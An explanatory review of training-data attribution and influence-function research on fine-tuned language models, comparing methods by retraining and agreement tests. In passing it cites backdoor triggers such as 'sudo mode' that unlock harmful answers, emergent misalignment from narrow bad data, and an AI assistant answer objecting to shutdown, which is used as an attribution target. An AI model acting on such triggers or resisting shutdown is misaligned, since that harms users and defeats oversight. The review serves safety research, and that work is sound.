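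$$\tilde{c}(A,B) = \frac{\hat{c}(A,B)}{\sqrt{c_A\, c_B}}$$

For instance, a cosine of 0.08 between two datasets whose internal cosines are 0.25 and 0.16 becomes $0.08/0.20 = 0.4$.

Pairs that shared a format class but not a task had corrected cosines near 0.4. Pairs that shared a task but not a format class had corrected cosines near 0, as did the 280 pairs that shared neither. By this measure, a mathematics question with the answer "B" resembles a trivia question with the answer "3" far more than it resembles the same mathematics question with the answer "True".

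The pattern held in eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. It was already present in early pretraining checkpoints and continued through instruction tuning, so instruction tuning didn't create it. Length is also unlikely to explain it, since most of these answers are only about one token long.

The experiment doesn't hold the task perfectly constant, though, because judging whether a proposed answer is true is different from choosing among four options, even when the underlying question is the same. Some of what Kim and colleagues call form may therefore be a difference in what the model has to do. The two comparisons also don't show how much a shared task adds when the formats already match, which is what would matter in a pool where every answer has the same format.

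Kim and colleagues then sorted the examples in Xia and colleagues' published selections by answer format, using simple rules that agreed with hand labels on 27 of 30 examples. For each format, they computed the ratio of its share of the selection to its share of the pool. Multiplying this ratio by the pool share gives the approximate share of the selection in the last column.

| Target | The target's own format | Share of the pool | Over-representation | Share of the selection |
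|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times | 3% |
| BBH | Worked reasoning | 3.2% | 2.4 times | 8% |
| TydiQA | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times | 48% |

The examples selected for each target included a larger share of that target's own format than the pool did. For MMLU, long free-form answers appeared at a fifth of their rate in the pool. The BBH figure depends on the rules for sorting examples, and falls to 1.7 times the pool rate under a broader definition of worked reasoning.

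These numbers also show that format wasn't the only factor. The pool had roughly 2,400 examples with a letter as the answer, and LESS selected only about 450 of them for MMLU, even though the selection had room for 13,533 examples. Something else in the gradients must have excluded the rest, and it may or may not have been content.

Matching the format may even be the right choice for raising a benchmark score, because a model that practises answering with letters does better on multiple-choice tests. Kim and colleagues accept this and dispute only the claim that similar gradients reveal similar skills. That claim matters more for attribution than for data selection. They cite a 2024 study by He and colleagues, where gradient matching against harmful examples returned lists, bullet points and mathematics questions. A developer looking for the source of a dangerous answer could easily mistake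 such a list for the cause.

It isn't clear how far the result extends to full influence functions, because Kim and colleagues compared gradients without a curvature matrix. If all multiple-choice answers push the parameters in a common direction, the curvature in that direction may be high, and $(G + \lambda I)^{-1}$ would then reduce the direction's weight. Grosse and colleagues report more abstract matches. For an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down, the 810-million-parameter model's top training texts merely shared words such as "continue" with the answer. The 52-billion-parameter model's top texts included a story in which a computer asks its crew to stay. However, these are judgements about whether the matches look sensible, and the texts came from pretraining rather than instruction tuning.

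Kim and colleagues recommend testing any gradient-based method on data where format and task vary independently. They also suggest rewriting all the answers in a pool in one format before selecting examples from it, to see whether the gradients then match examples by content and whether the resulting model improves.

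## Do influence scores predict how a fine-tuned language model behaves?

An influence score predicts how the model would change if a training example had more or less weight. Researchers can check this prediction by retraining the model with the new weight. With less compute, they can instead check whether the top-ranked examples are the kind that should have mattered.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Li, Zhao and colleagues found that influence functions did poorly in most settings, relying mostly on the check that requires less computation. They fine-tuned two chat models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-instruct, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. They compared the plain gradient dot product with LiSSA and DataInf, two approximations of the full influence function. They also tried RepSim, which uses no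 gradients and ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representation of each is to its representation of the output.

The training data for the first task combined 20 harmful requests and their answers with 230 harmless instruction examples. Training on this mix raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2 answered from 0.24% to 90.48%. After training on harmless examples alone, the share was 0.48%, so the harmful examples as a group caused the increase. An attribution method should therefore rank one of these harmful examples first when the model gives a harmful answer.

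In the other tasks, the top-ranked example was correct if it had the same emotion label, grammatical transformation, type of arithmetic or backdoor trigger (a phrase such as "sudo mode" that unlocks harmful answers) as the output. The table shows the percentage of Llama-2's top-ranked examples that were correct.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 20 of 40 examples | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
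| Harmful data, 20 of 250 examples | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotion, five classes | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammar, ten classes | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic, ten classes | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, one trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Backdoor, five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

Of the 250 examples, 20 were harmful, so a random choice would be right 8% of the time. The dot product and LiSSA did much worse than that. For an answer that explained how to commit insider trading, both ranked an explanation of linear regression first, and DataInf ranked a list of ways to recycle paper first.

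RepSim's lead is partly due to how the tests define a correct answer. Except for the harmful data, Li and colleagues mostly assume that examples of the same class matter most, and a method that looks for similar texts will tend to find examples of the same class whether or not they changed the model. RepSim's near-perfect scores also cover only the top-ranked example. On Mistral, with 20 harmful examples among 250, its top 20 included only 16.1% of the harmful ones.

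Li and colleagues retrained both models on the examples that each method selected. RepSim's selections gave better results on emotion and grammar, while all the methods did about equally well on arithmetic. Retraining shows which examples are useful for learning a task, which is related to, but different from, which examples caused a particular answer.

### Why the scores might fail

Li and colleagues blame the curvature correction first. They argue that in a large model with low-rank curvature, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, the inverse of the Hessian $H$ with its damping term $\lambda$ is close to a constant:

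$$(H + \lambda I)^{-1} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} I$$

The correction would then multiply every score by the same number and leave the dot product's ranking unchanged. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and the dot product fit this explanation.

However, their illustration uses random matrices rather than a language model's curvature, and the approximation fails in high-curvature directions, where the correction matters. If the curvature in one direction is 10 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the correct factor is $1/10.1$, or about 0.1, while the approximation gives $1/0.1$, or 10. There may be few such directions, but training gradients tend to lie in them. A better approximation could therefore still help, as EK-FAC did in the experiments by Grosse and colleagues.

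A second explanation is that influence functions assume training has reached a minimum. Li and colleagues computed scores at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that the influence methods' accuracy was unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. They suggest that gradients near the end of training no longer point consistently towards a minimum.

Their most fundamental objection is that a change in parameters need not mean a change in behaviour. They compared versions of Llama-2 trained on different data:

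| Versions compared | Difference in harmful requests answered | Distance between parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original and harmless data | 0.24 points | 0.13 |
| Original and harmful data | 90.71 points | 0.13 |
| Harmless and mixed data | 90.00 points | 0.16 |
| Harmful and mixed data | 0.47 points | 0.16 |

An influence score multiplies the parameter shift by the target's gradient, so two shifts of equal length can have opposite scores. In this experiment, the length of the shift clearly didn't predict safety, but the result would be a stronger objection if the experiment had compared the model's behaviour with the influence score.

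### Predicting a loss and predicting an answer

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the linear datamodeling score to test attribution to sentences in a prompt. For training data, according to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, it measures how well attribution predicts the outputs of models retrained on random subsets:

1. Draw many random subsets $S_k$ of the training data, and train a model $\theta_k$ on each.
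2. Predict each model's output by adding up the scores $s_i$ of the examples in its subset.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the measured outputs $f(\theta_k)$:

$$\text{score} = \text{rank correlation}\Big(\sum_{i \in S_k} s_i,\; f(\theta_k)\Big)$$

For language models, $f$ is typically the loss or log-probability of a fixed answer. The correlation depends on the order of these outputs, not on whether the generated text changes. Suppose four retrained ferry models assign the answer "seven" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. An attribution method that predicts this order gets a perfect score, even though all four models write "seven" if each writes its most likely token. A drop from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the answer to "five", although the log-probability falls by only 0.04.

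Random subsets are also bad at revealing the effect of repeated information. If ten training documents give the departure time and any one of them is enough to teach it, a random half of the data will lack all ten only about once in 1,024 draws. Nearly all the retrained models will therefore give the same time, leaving almost no variation to predict, even though deleting all ten documents would change the answer.

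A more direct test removes one example at a time. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, left one example out of a single training step, kept everything else the same, and measured the change in loss on a validation text. They compared the result with estimates that follow the example's effect through the rest of training. For plain gradient descent, the estimated change in the loss on text $z'$ from leaving out example $z$ at step $s$ is

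$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(z', \theta_T)^\top \Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\Big] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

TracIn omits the product in brackets, which describes how later steps shrink or redirect the effect. With one parameter, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each later step multiplies the effect by 0.8, so about 11% of it remains after ten steps.

Deng and colleagues found a simple source of error in this formula. Developers train most modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that averages gradients over time and rescales each parameter, while existing estimates assume plain gradient descent. Correcting this raised the rank correlation with the measured effects in every setting:

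| Model and training data | Learning rate | Assuming gradient descent | Following AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier, digits | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small image classifier, digits | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

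The lowest correlations are for a small classifier, so small models aren't necessarily easy to attribute. The remaining error comes mainly from treating each training step as linear. It grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move further from the point where the approximation holds, and with the number of steps left, because the errors accumulate. The correlation of 0.665 for Llama is respectable, but it required a very low learning rate. At the highest rate tested on that model, the corrected estimate's correlation was only 0.276, and this was for predicting a loss, not the text the model generates.

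### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the forecast against behaviour. They wanted to change how often a model abstains, or declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters:

1. Take 300 unanswerable questions with suitable refusals, and use the refusals' average log-probability as the target.
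2. Rank the fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC, and select equal numbers from the top ("helpful") and the bottom ("harmful").
3. Delete the selected examples, double their weight or rewrite their answers, which changes 2.5% of the training data.
4. Train again from the same starting model, with the data in the same order, and count how often the new model abstains.

The selected examples look sensible. One from the helpful end pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. One from the harmful end pairs a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know" with an answer that compares them anyway.

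Even so, deleting or upweighting the selected examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't produce a steady increase or decrease either. The models abstained more often when Luo and colleagues rewrote the answers as refusals, and less often when they rewrote them to encourage answering. Both effects were much larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples.

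They repeated the experiment with refusals of unsafe requests on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2. The table shows scores on two of the safety benchmarks, where higher is safer.

| Change to the training data | Predicted effect | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.841 | 0.937 |
| Double the weight of helpful examples | Higher | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| Delete harmful examples | Higher | 0.825 | 0.932 |
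| Double the weight of harmful examples | Lower | 0.863 | 0.935 |
| Delete helpful examples | Lower | 0.825 | 0.947 |
| Rewrite helpful examples as refusals | Higher | 0.859 | 0.952 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | Higher | 0.844 | 0.917 |
| Rewrite helpful examples to comply | Lower | 0.416 | 0.514 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | Lower | 0.631 | 0.677 |

Across the study's five benchmarks of this kind, deleting or upweighting examples moved the benchmark score in the predicted direction in only 8 of 20 cases. Seven of those eight were predicted declines, and the score declined in 16 of the 20 cases. Deleting random examples also lowered the score on all five benchmarks. The influence scores were therefore of little or no use in predicting whether these benchmark scores would rise or fall.

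The rewriting results don't support the forecast, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge, because influence functions predict the effect of the original answer and rewriting replaces it. The ranking seems to find examples that are useful to rewrite when changing a model's behaviour, but it doesn't identify which examples taught the old behaviour. In the safety experiment, rewriting helpful examples as refusals also worsened the model's score on XSTest, which checks for needless refusals of harmless requests, from 0.516 to 0.252.

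It's unclear why the forecast was wrong. EK-FAC's estimate of the effect on the refusals' log-probability may have been inaccurate, or the log-probability may have changed as predicted without changing how often the model refused. Other examples in the data may also have trained the model to behave the same way. Reporting the change in log-probability alongside the change in behaviour would distinguish between the first two possibilities.

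### When filtering changes behaviour

Removing influential examples has worked in other experiments. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data, such as wrong medical advice or insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on four datasets, each half bad and half benign. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest influence scores and trained again. A language model judged how "evil" or sycophantic the new model's answers were.

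Ordinary influence functions explain the loss on particular texts. Concept Influence explains how active a concept is inside the model. If $a(x; \theta)$ is the model's internal activity at one layer and $v$ is a direction in that space associated with evil answers, the target is

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a(x; \theta)$$

The rest of the influence formula stays the same. The target no longer depends on one exact wording, which should reduce matches based on shared phrases or format.

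Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the trait in every setting, and training on only the most influential examples consistently raised it. On Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. These results are good evidence that the selected examples affect behaviour, because Kowal and colleagues retrained the models and judged new answers.

The task was probably easier than the one Luo and colleagues set, because half of each dataset was bad. Li and colleagues also got high accuracy when half of their data was harmful, but not when 8% was. Developers usually have to find a few bad examples among many ordinary ones.

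A much simpler method, the vector filter, also came close. It scores a training text by $v \cdot a(x)$, which measures how strongly the model's activations on the text point in the evil direction, without estimating what training on the text would do. Kowal and colleagues found that such shortcuts often matched ordinary influence functions, so in this setting recognising bad texts was often about as useful as estimating their influence. The filter took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while an influence function took 1,161 seconds.

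### The right fact, or something that goes with it

An influential training example may share the property of interest with the output, or only a feature that tends to occur with that property. To tell these apart, *Under the Influence* trains one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that have the property. It then considers only cases where the first model succeeds and the second fails. The models are GPT-2-style networks trained from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens.

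The properties include four grammatical patterns. One allows "There are few cars" but not "There are all cars", and up to 86% of the ten sentences that influence methods ranked highest had this pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%, but many of the other sentences were still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to write "the boy hurt himself".

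Attribution was harder for facts. On the model trained on Wikipedia, at most 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, 19% mentioned both parts and 66% mentioned only one.

Some of those apparent misses may be correct. The filtering also removed many sentences that mentioned only one of the two names, as long as that name wasn't too common. The scoring counts these sentences as errors, but their absence could partly explain why the model failed after filtering. Even the full removal lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts by only 3.2 points, from 20.5%, which suggests that models often learn or guess facts from indirect evidence.

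Yu and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by using invented facts. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA to learn, for example, that an invented function always returns a certain value. They changed one property of the training data at a time and measured how many of the documents that teach a fact ranked at the top.

With one document per fact, TRAK, which compares compressed gradients and corrects for curvature, found about 90% of the documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, while EK-FAC's share fell from 70% to 45%. Adding distractors, documents with the same format as the question but about other functions, reduced TRAK's share to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. Increasing the number of different facts had a smaller effect.

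RepSim did poorly throughout, although it had beaten every influence method in Li and colleagues' tests. The two results are compatible, because a method could score well in those tests by finding examples of the same kind as the output, whereas here it must find the one fact that the answer depends on. BM25, a search formula that matches words and gives rare ones more weight, did well because the invented names appear in both the question and the right documents.

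Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model gives a training token probability $p$, the gradient of the usual loss equals the gradient of the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, multiplied by $1 - p$:

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big) = (1-p)\, \nabla\Big(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

Once the model has learned a fact, $p$ is close to 1 for the token that states it. At $p = 0.99$ the factor $1 - p$ is 0.01, while a filler word with $p = 0.6$ has a factor of 0.4. The most informative token can therefore lose almost all its weight and contribute little to the document's average.

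The proposed remedy is to use the log-odds gradient and count only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting with distractors, the simple dot product found 1% of the right documents. Making one of these changes raised this to 30% or 35%, depending on the change, and making both raised it to 100%. Rules that depended on an object's attributes remained harder.

An influence function estimates the effect of giving a training example a little more weight, and that effect is small if the model already knows what the example teaches. A low score under the usual loss can therefore be correct. But a developer who wants to know which document taught the model a fact can't rely on that score, because the document may have mattered a great deal earlier in training.

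Yu and colleagues therefore ran a retraining test on a separate set of facts, FTRACE-TREX. They removed the top-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured the drop in factual accuracy. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds raised TRAK's drop from 8% to 40%. With both changes, EK-FAC's drop rose from 30% to 46% and the dot product's from 7% to 23%. These gains show that better scores can predict what a retrained model will get wrong, at least for short facts.

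### Twelve methods that mostly disagree

When retraining takes too much computation, one can still check whether different methods agree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 methods on seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The methods use gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, or shared words. Schoenegger and Roth fine-tuned each model with LoRA on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination.

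Methods that use different kinds of information mostly disagreed. Rank correlations were also considerably lower than those in a 2021 study of BERT models by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, which suggests that agreement found on older classifiers may not hold for newer language models.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two randomly chosen documents another method ranked higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between two gradient methods, one adjusted for the optimiser and the other for curvature, accuracy was 56% on general instruction data, 11 to 20 points lower than on the other tasks.

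Schoenegger and Roth found that some gradient methods' pairwise rankings predicted each other well even though their rank correlations averaged close to zero. They conclude that such methods agree on relative importance but not on the whole ranking. The same results could also occur if the methods agree for some outputs and contradict each other for others, because the test fits a separate predictor for each output and that predictor can reverse the order. If two methods rank 80% of pairs in opposite ways, the predictor still reaches about 80% accuracy.

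The comparison shows that the choice of method can determine which training data is blamed. Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make. The comparison can't show which method is right, because it includes no retraining.

### Tracing whole sentences

These experiments come close to an ordinary chat model's answer in different respects:

| Study | Model trained | What the scores explain | What the main check measures |
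|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Chat models, LoRA | An answer | Whether the top example is of the expected kind |
| Deng and colleagues | Up to 1 billion parameters | Loss on validation text | Change in that loss |
| Luo and colleagues | 1 to 7 billion parameters | Log-probability of 300 refusals | How often the retrained model refuses |
| Kowal and colleagues | 7 and 8 billion parameters, LoRA | Activity of a concept | A judge's rating of new answers |
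| *Under the Influence* | GPT-2 type, from scratch | A short sentence | Whether top sentences have the property |
| Yu and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, LoRA | One token | Whether the right documents rank highest |
| Schoenegger and Roth | Base models, LoRA | A document | Agreement between methods |

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, explain whole sentences that a model wrote itself. Their method, DABGO, reverses the usual question and asks how training on the output would change the model's loss on each training text. They take ten small steps that make the output more likely, giving parameters $\theta_-$, and ten from the same starting point that make it less likely, giving $\theta_+$. The score of a training text $x$ is

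$$\big|L(x, \theta_-) - L(x, \theta_+)\big|$$

The reversal makes sense because the standard influence formula multiplies two gradients with a symmetric matrix between them. When the target is a loss, swapping the training text and the target therefore gives the same effect for small changes. The reversal also saves computation because it needs only the loss of each training text, not its gradient.

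Berdoz and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on books from Project Gutenberg. To evaluate the rankings, they took one training step on the top-ranked texts and measured the percentage change in the probability of the generated sentence.

| Texts chosen by | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Gutenberg, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.6 | 8.8 | 50.0 |
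| TrackStar (compressed gradients) | 3.9 | 8.9 | 56.2 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 215.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 103.0 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 77.7 | 355.1 |

The measure counts changes in either direction, so a text that makes the sentence less likely also raises the score. It also reflects the effect of extra training on a text, which may differ from the effect of leaving that text out of training.

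Berdoz and colleagues retrained the Gutenberg model without the 20, 50 or 100 texts (100 is about 0.6% of the training set) that each method ranked highest for four generated sentences. Removing DABGO's choices consistently raised the loss on those sentences more than removing the choices of BM25, TrackStar or Gecko. This is unusually direct evidence for open-ended text, but it comes from four sentences and a model trained on about 2 million tokens. As in the deletion tests on prompts, they rescored the original sentences and didn't generate new ones with the retrained models.
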